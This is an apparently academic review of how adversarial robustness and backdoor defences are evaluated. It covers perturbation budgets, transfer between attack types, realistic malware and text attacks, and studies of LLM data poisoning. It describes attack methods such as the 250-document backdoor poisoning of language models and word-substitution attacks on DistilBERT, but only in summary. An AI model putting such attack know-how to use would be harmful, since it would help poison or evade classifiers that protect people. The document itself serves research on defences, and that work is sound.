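A convolutional network was the best configuration on each of the six datasets, despite growing interest in attention-based networks. Updating all parameters for 50 passes gave the best results overall, and the top network, a large convolutional network trained with TRADES, averaged about 66% accuracy over all datasets and perturbation types. Larger networks and those trained with TRADES did better on average. The advantage of TRADES grew with network size but disappeared for attention-based networks. The results for network size and TRADES are weaker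 evidence of transfer than the convolutional networks' lead on all six datasets, because an average over 30 combinations of dataset and perturbation can hide exceptions.

The best kind of pre-training depended on how the networks were fine-tuned, so a comparison under only one protocol would have led to advice that did not hold under all of them. Networks with robust pre-training, which means adversarial training during the pre-training stage, took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five passes over the data, and again when it changed only the last layer. With 50 passes of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth, and a network with ordinary supervised pre-training came first.

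The *Guide* also recommends fine-tuning with a different penalty from the one used in robust pre-training. Among the robustly pre-trained networks, the best configuration switched penalties on five of the six datasets, although the average difference was not statistically significant. All these networks had been pre-trained with standard adversarial training, so switching always meant switching to TRADES, which did better in general and could explain the result more simply. Separating the effect of switching from the effect of TRADES would require networks pre-trained with TRADES.

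The study also measured how closely the ranking of configurations under one perturbation type matched the ranking under another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strength of the correlation was 0.85 among large networks and 0.61 among small ones. A good result against ℓ∞ attacks is therefore weaker evidence that a network will also do well on blurred images if the network is small. These findings apply to small training sets and to networks of at most 90 million parameters.

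### Testing on a population of classifiers

The *Guide* varies the defender's network but not the attacker's knowledge of it. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, vary the attacker's model as well. They object that researchers usually evaluate adversarial training on a narrow and homogeneous set of models. Their testbed, DUMBer, has three tasks, each with two classes: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task, they trained 240 target models, one for every combination of:

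- two data sources, with images collected through either Bing or Google;
- three architectures, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11;
- four class balances in the training data, from 50/50 to 20/80;
- ten training strategies, one ordinary and nine that mix in altered images.

Each task has 24 source models, all with ordinary training, and the attacker works on one of them. A source model can match the target in data source, architecture and class balance, or differ in any or all of them. Seven of the 13 attacks use the source model to compute their changes. The other six are simple edits, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black box. Marchiori and colleagues report over 130,000 evaluations in total, though the counts they list come to 129,600.

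They measure a defence by how much of an attack's success it removes. If $S_0$ is the attack's success rate against the model with ordinary training and $S_1$ its success rate against the defended model, the mitigation rate is

$$\mathrm{AMR}=\frac{S_0-S_1}{S_0}$$

A defence that cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 40% scores +50%. If the rate instead rises from 4% to 6%, the defence scores −50%, although the first change affects 40 images in every 100 and the second affects only two.

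Adaptive training and curriculum training were the most successful strategies across the population. Both train on altered images and gradually strengthen the alterations, but adaptive training generates the images during training, while curriculum training prepares them in advance. Adaptive training reduced an attack's success by up to 96.69% on bikes and motorbikes, and often reduced the success of the strongest attacks by more than 60% on all tasks. Eight of the nine strategies left performance on unaltered images almost unchanged. The ninth, which combined images from two attacks, lowered it by about 4%.

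Adversarial training worked best when the attacker's model had the same architecture as the target. A different data source clearly reduced its benefit on the men-and-women task but much less on the other two, so even the effect of a mismatch did not fully carry over between tasks. Some combinations had ten or fewer usable results, and Marchiori and colleagues warn against reading much into those.

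The defended model was more vulnerable than the undefended one in 20.53% of assessments. Pairs of models that differed in all three respects accounted for 28.7% of these failures, and pairs that matched in all three accounted for only 1.6%, partly because the first kind of pair is six times as common. If the overall rate applies to all pairs alike, I estimate that adversarial training increased vulnerability in roughly 24% of cases for pairs that differed in all three respects and 8% for pairs that matched in all three. About 73% of the failures involved attacks that originally succeeded less than a fifth of the time, where a small change produces a large negative score. Against the strongest attacks, the average loss in a failure was under 3%.

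The population is less varied than its size suggests. All three architectures are convolutional and date from before 2016. Most of the strategies add a fixed set of altered images, whereas the standard method repeatedly attacks the current version of the network. Adaptive training is the closest to the standard method, which may be why it did so well. DUMBer is good evidence that a defence's benefit varies with the attacker's model, but it can't show how the nine strategies would rank on transformers.

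### The usual choice of models and data

Narrow testing is common in research on backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might add a yellow square to some training photographs of stop signs and label them as speed-limit signs. The classifier then recognises ordinary stop signs but reads those with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Defences try to find the poisoned images, detect the backdoor or remove it.

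Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Most papers used three datasets and one to three types of model, usually including a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% were tested on the full ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

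The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, three convolutional networks and one transformer. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace reduced the attacks' success to about 7% on one of the convolutional networks but only to about 51% on the transformer. The ranking of the defences also changed with the dataset. NAD, which retrains the network to remove the backdoor, gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100 but ruined the classifier's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Metasift, which looks for clean images in the training set, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet. It stopped nearly all attacks there and kept accuracy between 66% and 80%, but on CIFAR-100 it left the classifier with an accuracy of about 12%.

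These reversals may partly reflect the default settings that Abad and colleagues used for every defence, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they are. NAD might work on ImageNet if a developer tuned it for that dataset. But the defaults are the relevant test for someone who wants to use a published defence without tuning it.

They advise making evaluations more diverse, not just larger. Adding ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 to a test on ResNet-18 triples the number of models, but a defence that depends on some peculiarity of ResNets would pass all three tests. Adding one transformer would be more likely to expose that dependence. They also recommend using both easy and hard datasets, and both old and recent attacks.

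### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Testing on large models is so expensive that researchers often use small ones. König and colleagues call a model a proxy if it follows the original training recipe with far less computation. As they point out, researchers can train many proxies, change one thing at a time and repeat each run, which lets them be confident about cause and effect at the small scale. Proxies can also predict large models' performance well. In one case they cite, developers accurately forecast the performance of a language model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. The main risk is to external validity, because an effect found in a proxy may change with size or with another part of the recipe.

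Most of the direct evidence comes from research on choosing training data for language models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text. For every pair of collections, they tested whether small models' results predicted which collection would give better results at one billion parameters. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were correct about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

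Tiny models were enough to predict results on some question-answering benchmarks, while other benchmarks remained hard to predict at every size. One reason is that small models may score no better than chance, a problem that *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also describes. Magnusson and colleagues found that measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, often helps because the probability can improve before the count does.

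Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a weakness in the usual procedure, which trains every proxy with the same settings for the sake of fairness. On a model with 125 million parameters, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of two versions of a dataset. They explain such reversals with an approximation for one training step:

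$$\Delta\ell\approx-\eta\,a+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,b$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the change in the model's error on held-out text, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a$ measures how well the training data move the model in a direction that lowers this error, and $b$ measures how much the error surface curves in that direction. Suppose one invented dataset has $a=1$ and $b=10$, and another has $a=0.8$ and $b=2$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the error by 0.0095 and the second by 0.0079. At 0.1, the second lowers it more, by 0.07 compared with 0.05.

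Large-scale developers tune the training settings to the data they choose, so Wang and colleagues want small proxy models to predict the result after tuning. They train the proxies with a very small learning rate, which makes the second term negligible. With this change, the rank correlation between the proxies and tuned models with one billion parameters rose above 0.95 across 23 datasets. *DataDecide* reached its 80% on an easier problem, because its large models used settings from a general formula instead of settings tuned to each dataset.

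Neither study measured robustness, and the evidence on how model size affects it is mixed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares existing image models and finds that each tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in attack success rate. However, many of the alterations it tests are masks, noise and corruptions chosen without searching for a model's weak points. The larger models may also have had better training data, and König and colleagues warn that comparisons of existing models can't easily separate such causes.

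In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used attacks that search for weak points on language models fine-tuned to classify text. On film reviews, a strong attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a third task, comparing the lengths of two words, larger models were no more robust. Testing only film reviews would have shown a clear trend and wrongly suggested that larger models are generally harder to attack.

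Proxies for the training procedure can mislead in a similar way. The *Guide* suggests training only the last layer to find promising configurations with less compute, because the resulting ranking correlates well with the one from full fine-tuning. But the top three networks under that protocol all had robust pre-training, and no network with robust pre-training placed higher than ninth after full fine-tuning. Training only the last layer may be good enough for discarding poor candidates, but here it would not have identified the best network.

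Researchers extrapolating from small models must also decide which quantity to hold fixed. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer altered examples but more computation to become robust through adversarial training, so a comparison at equal numbers of examples favours the large model, while one at equal computation favours the small one. The same issue arises with backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data.

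## What the attacker is allowed to change

How large an attack that poisons 250 documents seems depends on whether researchers count the documents or measure their share of the training data. Researchers face a similar choice when they limit how much an attacker can alter a single image. They can cap the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞), the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). A network that withstands changes limited in one way may fail against changes limited in another, and for many systems no such limit describes what a real attacker can do.

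### Budgets that only partly overlap

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 image defences. For CIFAR-10 they used the standard budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If an attacker moves every one of them by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072\times\left(\tfrac{8}{255}\right)^2}=\sqrt{3072}\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx55.4\times0.0314\approx1.74$$

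This is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Conversely, an attacker who changes a single number by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget by a factor of about 16.

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size | Budgets it meets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every number by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | ℓ∞ |
| Every number by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 27.6 | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 |
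| One number by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ℓ2 and ℓ1 |
| Twelve numbers by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | ℓ1 |

None of the three budgets contains another, so robust accuracy under one gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy under the other two.

The general relation for an image of $d$ numbers is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this inequality to carry theoretical results from one measure to another. The ℓ2 length is greatest when all the numbers change by the same amount, and this maximum grows with the size of the image. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 permits an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1, roughly twice the usual ImageNet ℓ2 budget of 3.

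Sometimes one budget contains another, so robustness to every change in the larger budget guarantees robustness to every change in the smaller one. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a training method, tests networks against all three kinds of change at two settings. The first setting has an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so the ℓ2 budget contains the ℓ∞ budget, and any failure the ℓ∞ attack finds is one the ℓ2 attack should have found too. The second setting has budgets of 8/255 and 1.5. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget, so robustness to every permitted ℓ2 change no longer guarantees robustness to every permitted ℓ∞ change.

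The table shows extreme cases, and actual attacks may use less extreme ones. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) measured the largest change that a strong ℓ1 attack makes to any single number. On CIFAR-10, the median was 0.31, about ten times the usual ℓ∞ budget. With a cap on the change to each number, the attack could spread a change of about the same ℓ1 size more thinly, but the median was still 0.06, twice the budget. On ImageNet, the cap lowered the median from 0.46 to 0.016, just within the usual budget of 4/255. The budgets can therefore overlap more in practice than the extreme cases suggest, and how much depends on the dataset.

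The size of the budget also affects how defences rank. Suppose defence D classifies 50% of images correctly at a budget of 8/255 and 20% at 16/255, while defence E classifies 46% and 28%. D would rank above E at the smaller budget but below it at the larger one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. When they varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two. Some of these moves may be due to chance, since closely matched defences can swap places in a test with only 1,000 images. For ℓ∞, they found only one pair of defences whose order reversed above the usual budget, so most of the reshuffling on ImageNet probably happened at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images has more influence on the ranking.

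### Training against one kind of change

The geometry leaves open how far adversarial training against one kind of change helps with the others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested this with 32 attacks of five types on 100 ImageNet classes. Three types limited the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 size of the change. The fourth altered the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store a picture, and the fifth, elastic deformation, shifted neighbouring pixels together as if the picture were printed on rubber. Each type had six or seven budgets, each double the previous one. They trained ResNet-50 networks against each type at a range of budgets and then ran every attack on every network.

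Training against elastic deformation transferred poorly to other attacks. At budgets of 4 and above on this attack's scale, it generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered accuracy against all the other types. Someone who tested only elastic attacks would have concluded that these networks had become more robust.

The comparison between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training was more encouraging. Networks trained against ℓ2 changes did slightly worse against ℓ∞ attacks than networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, but better against everything else. Part of the reason may be that the ℓ2 budgets cover more of what the ℓ∞ budgets allow than the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 255, the paper's pairs of budgets run from 300 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ∞ up to 4,800 and 16. An ℓ2 budget of 4,800 includes every ℓ∞ change of up to about 12, which is most of the range allowed by the ℓ∞ budget of 16. But that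 ℓ∞ budget excludes a change of 17 to a single number, which the ℓ2 budget allows.

The conclusions depend on having tested a range of budgets. Kang and colleagues chose each range so that training at the smallest budget barely affected ordinary accuracy, while attacks at the largest did serious damage or altered the picture enough to confuse people. When they deliberately mismatched the ranges, ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger relative to the others than in the full results. The elastic attack was the hardest to run well, and they were not confident that it found the worst deformations. This makes the gain against elastic attacks less certain, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell against the other four types.

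These results may be consistent with the *Guide*, which found that large networks ranked in nearly the same order under one type of perturbation as under another. All of those networks had been fine-tuned against ℓ∞ changes. A network that does better than the others after ℓ∞ training may also do better on blurred images, even if a different kind of training would have helped all of them more.

### Goals that conflict

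Failure to transfer is a smaller problem than outright conflict, in which resisting one kind of change makes a network vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that such conflicts exist in a simple artificial setting. Each example belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ and consists of one strong value and $d$ weak ones:

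$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. Each weak value is almost all noise, but together they identify the class well.

In an invented case with $p_0=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, one classifier uses only the strong value and another adds up the weak ones. For class +1, the sum of the weak values averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of $2\eta=0.06$ can lower every weak value by 0.06, which moves the average sum to −300, but can hardly affect the strong value. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong value from +1 to −1, but can lower the average sum only to 298.

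| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads only the strong value | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak values | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A better classifier would not solve the problem. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower the weak values of an example from class +1, and the ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong value of an example from class −1. Both altered examples then have a strong value of +1 with probability $p_0$ and weak values that average $-\eta$. Because they follow the same distribution, any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same is true with the classes swapped. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier therefore has an error rate of at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of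 the image.

The proof relies on two balanced classes, independent weak values and one strong value that small ℓ∞ changes can't reverse. It also relies on the attackers' budgets, because the classifier that reads only the strong value would resist both attacks if the ℓ1 budget were below 1. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such data are much simpler than real data, so the theorem shows that robustness goals can conflict, but not that they must conflict for photographs.

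MNIST comes close to such a conflict. As section two described, a network can resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 by effectively rounding pixels to black or white. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 can raise 15 black pixels to just above 0.5, and rounding then turns them white. Tramèr and Boneh found thresholds of this kind in the first layer of a network trained against ℓ∞ changes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) later reported that a network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 90.3% against ℓ∞ attacks, 13.6% against ℓ2 attacks and 4.2% against ℓ1 attacks.

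On CIFAR-10, the conflict was much milder. Tramèr and Boneh scored networks against a union of threat models, counting an image as correct only if the network withstood every permitted kind of change to it. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8, a network trained only on ℓ∞ changes scored 71.0% against ℓ∞ attacks but 16.4% against the union. Training on whichever change was more harmful for each image raised the union score to 61.1%. The best network trained only on ℓ1 changes scored 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks, so without any conflict one network could have scored up to 66.2% against the union. Defending against both attacks lowered the score by about five points, far less than the theorem's worst case.

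Maini and colleagues showed that part of the drop in performance came from the training method. Tramèr and Boneh had run a separate attack for each kind of change and trained the network either on the most harmful result (the "max" strategy) or on all of them (the "average" strategy). Maini and colleagues' method, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack. At every step it tries an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 move and keeps the one that increases the network's error most. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

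| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

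The network trained with multi steepest descent scored only 2.7 points lower against ℓ∞ attacks than the one trained on ℓ∞ alone, which is within the sampling error of a test with 1,000 images. It did slightly better against ℓ2 attacks than the network trained on ℓ2 alone. So at these budgets, the goals of resisting ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks hardly conflict. The network trained only on ℓ1 changes did badly even against ℓ1 attacks, because it had learned to resist the particular attack used in training and other ℓ1 attacks succeeded.

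Which of the two older strategies did better depended on the dataset. "Max" beat "average" on MNIST, 42.1% to 34.9%, but "average" beat "max" on CIFAR-10, 40.6% to 34.9%. Multi steepest descent beat them both on each dataset, reaching 58.4% on MNIST. The network trained only on ℓ2 changes reached 69.2% against ℓ2 attacks, about 11 points higher, so some conflict may remain on MNIST. Maini and colleagues provide evidence against the pessimistic reading of the theorem for particular budgets and datasets, but they don't refute the theorem, which concerns a different kind of data.

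Resisting any one of several kinds of change may also not be enough, because an attacker can combine them. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed a partial rotation or shift with a partial ℓ∞ change, their network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Several later methods also train against multiple kinds of change, but their papers don't all define robustness to a union the same way. *S2O* counts an image only if the network withstands every attack on it, so the score can't exceed the network's lowest score against a single attack. *Generalist++* (2025) instead averages the scores against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Averaging can hide a serious weakness. In the table above, the network trained only on ℓ∞ changes averages 41.3% over the three attacks, but its union score is 15.6%.

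### Cheap attacks and realistic ones

So far, the attacker could set each pixel independently. Most other systems don't allow this. A spam filter or malware detector first converts an object $z$, such as a message or a program, into a list of numbers called features. The classifier receives this list, written $\phi(z)$, where $\phi$ is the conversion. Feature space is the set of all such lists, and problem space is the set of real objects. An attack in feature space changes the numbers directly, while an attack in problem space changes $z$ itself, and the result still has to work as a message or a program.

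Nearly any list of pixel values is a picture. A malware detector, however, might record which functions a program imports and how often each byte occurs, and many combinations of these numbers correspond to no working program. A small change is also harder to define for programs. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that malware authors can alter almost any feature by adding useless sections or system calls. These additions can change the features a lot without affecting what the program does.

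Realistic attacks are slow and take expertise to build, so developers would like to train on unrealistic ones that are quicker and easier to produce. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether this works on three tasks. For each task, they hardened one copy of a classifier with unrealistic altered examples and another with the same number of realistic ones, then tested both copies against realistic attacks.

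In the text task, the small language model DistilBERT classified film reviews, tweets and news articles. DeepWordBug, the attack that takes little compute, misspells important words, for example changing "poorly" to "pKorly". TextFooler, the realistic attack, replaces words with others of similar meaning. A proofreading program removed 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3% of those from TextFooler.

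The second task was to detect botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control, from statistics about internet traffic. These statistics constrain one another; for instance, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the average number of bytes per connection. The attack that needed less computation was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard search that repeatedly moves the features in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. PGD does not enforce the constraints, and none of its examples satisfied them. The realistic attack, FENCE, also uses the classifier's error to choose its changes but adjusts related features together, so all of its examples satisfied the constraints.

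The third task was to detect Windows malware with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the program file and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared AIMED with PGD and with two versions of a search called MoEvA2, one that respects known constraints on the features and one that ignores them.

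The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack. For botnets and malware, this is the share of altered malicious examples that the classifier still detects.

| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
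| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

Training on examples that take little compute to generate gave full protection for botnets, partial protection for text and essentially none for malware. On text, it brought between an eighth and a third of the improvement that training on TextFooler examples did. Against PWWS, another attack that substitutes synonyms, the share was between about a third and just over half. Training on TextFooler examples improved accuracy against PWWS by 13 to 27 points, so protection against one realistic attack carried over to another of the same kind.

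The malware gain of 0.6 points is well within the sampling error, which is between two and three points for roughly 1,000 test files. Both versions of MoEvA2 slightly lowered accuracy. All the examples from the constrained version satisfied the known constraints, but this didn't make them useful. A real program must satisfy these constraints, but an example can satisfy all of them without corresponding to any program.

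The extra time needed to generate realistic examples varies between tasks as much as their benefit does. For text, a realistic example from TextFooler took 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.15 for an unrealistic one from DeepWordBug. For malware, a realistic example from AIMED took 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 for an unrealistic one from PGD, or more than 22,000 times as long. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to use unrealistic examples in the malware task, where they didn't help. Dyrmishi and colleagues quadrupled the number of unrealistic examples for text and malware, and robust accuracy still did not improve. They conclude that if such examples don't help at a small scale, they never will. A fourfold increase on two tasks is too little evidence for that conclusion, but it does suggest that the problem lies in the kind of example.

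### Direction and size of the changes

To explain the contrast, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks move an example. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Their measure of size, which they call aggressiveness, is

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is straight-line distance, $x$ is the original example, $\hat x$ is the altered one, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the classifier correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 0.5 means the attack moved the example by half the distance between $x$ and $x^{nn}$. For text, $D$ is measured between the language model's internal representations of the sentences.

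| Task | Similarity of direction | Size of cheap changes | Size of realistic changes | Protection from cheap examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text (reviews and tweets) | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 | partial |
| Botnets | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 | full |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 | none |

The malware result fits this account well. The realistic attack moved programs in a different direction from the easily generated examples and about 2,000 times as far, so training on those examples covered a region that real attacks moved out of. AIMED also changed many features that describe imported functions, whereas MoEvA2 changed almost only the byte frequencies.

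The measures do not explain why text and botnets differ. Realistic and unrealistic changes are about as similar in direction for text as for botnets, and their sizes match better for text, yet protection was complete only for botnets. On two of the three botnets, the realistic changes were about four times as large as the unrealistic ones. The variety of the changes may matter more. TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's misspellings, by 72% for positive film reviews, so the misspellings left part of the vulnerable region uncovered. In the Neris botnet data, both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a classifier that learned to resist changes to it would have resisted both.

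Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations, particularly because the classifiers and hardening procedures also differed. The PGD examples for malware had a further disadvantage because they were not generated on the random forest they were used to retrain. PGD needs a classifier whose output varies smoothly, so Dyrmishi and colleagues generated the examples on a neural network instead.

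A newer experiment avoids that difficulty. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a neural network that reads program files as images. They generated PGD examples on the network itself, retrained it monthly on Windows malware from 2024, and tested it on the following month's samples. Their realistic attack, MalGuise, reroutes function calls through extra code that doesn't affect what the program does.

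PGD fooled the undefended detector every time, and MalGuise fooled it 13% of the time. Training on MalGuise examples cut MalGuise's success rate to between 3% and 5%, but PGD still succeeded every time. Training on PGD examples protected well against PGD but not consistently against MalGuise. MalGuise did about as well as before, or better, against nearly all PGD-trained detectors at two of the three false-alarm rates tested. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the model and the threat together.

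Robustness also did not transfer between sizes of the same attack. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the best detector trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 missed 70% of PGD attacks at 8/255, while its counterpart trained at 8/255 missed 9%.

The malware results agree across two kinds of classifier and two realistic attacks, so the random forest alone can't account for them. They also show that a result in feature space can overstate the danger. A PGD success rate of 100% means that pixel values that evade the detector exist, but an attacker also needs a working program that produces them. For the undefended detector, MalGuise's 13% success rate is the better guide to what an attacker could do.

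### Robust networks and human categories

Image researchers limited attackers to small changes partly because such changes rarely alter what people see. A network that ignores these changes agrees with people in one respect. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a network also sorts pictures into categories much as people do.

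One study used four ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, all adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For each pair of networks, the researchers searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

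Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about chance, on the pictures designed to divide it from another network. The majority choice among the other people who saw a picture matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' low average was a result of the design, because the two networks always gave opposite answers. Any person therefore agreed with exactly one of them, and the average agreement over the four networks had to be about 50%. One network could still have agreed with people far more often than its rivals, but none of the four did. Simulations by Reznik and colleagues confirm that a network with human-like categories would have scored about 86%.

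Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. The pictures were chosen to make robust networks disagree, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher. Because the comparison included no networks with ordinary training, it can't show whether adversarial training brought the categories closer to human ones. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier study with simpler images, in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

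The budget may explain the gap. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same label within a small distance of each training image. It doesn't directly constrain how the network labels pictures farther away, and the search could produce pictures well outside that distance. The networks can therefore be as robust as their benchmark scores indicate and still draw boundaries elsewhere that people would not. All 21 networks came from work on a single threat model, ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet. Training against different changes might lead to different boundaries, but Reznik and colleagues leave open whether those would be closer to human ones.

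## How robustness is measured

Researchers who use the same dataset, network and perturbation budget can still report different robust accuracies because they run different attacks. Each figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since an attack can miss perturbations that cause errors. Extending an attack's search can lower the figure but can't raise it.

A weak attack can therefore create a finding. The table gives invented results for two defences, each tested on 1,000 images.

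| | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong before any attack | 150 | 150 |
| Harmful change exists, and even a weak attack finds it | 350 | 380 |
| Harmful change exists, but only a strong attack finds it | 280 | 30 |
| No harmful change exists | 220 | 440 |

After the weak attack, D classifies 500 images correctly (50%) and E classifies 470 (47%), so D seems more robust. After the strong attack, D's accuracy is 22% and E's is 44%. Both weak-attack figures are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but D's is much further from the true value.

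### Gradients that mislead an attack

Most attacks search for an image that fools the network by following the gradient, a list of slopes that measure how fast the network's error rises as each pixel value increases. The search fails if the slopes are zero, if they vary too erratically to guide it, or if a step in the network, such as rounding, has no useful slope. Even then, the network may be as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

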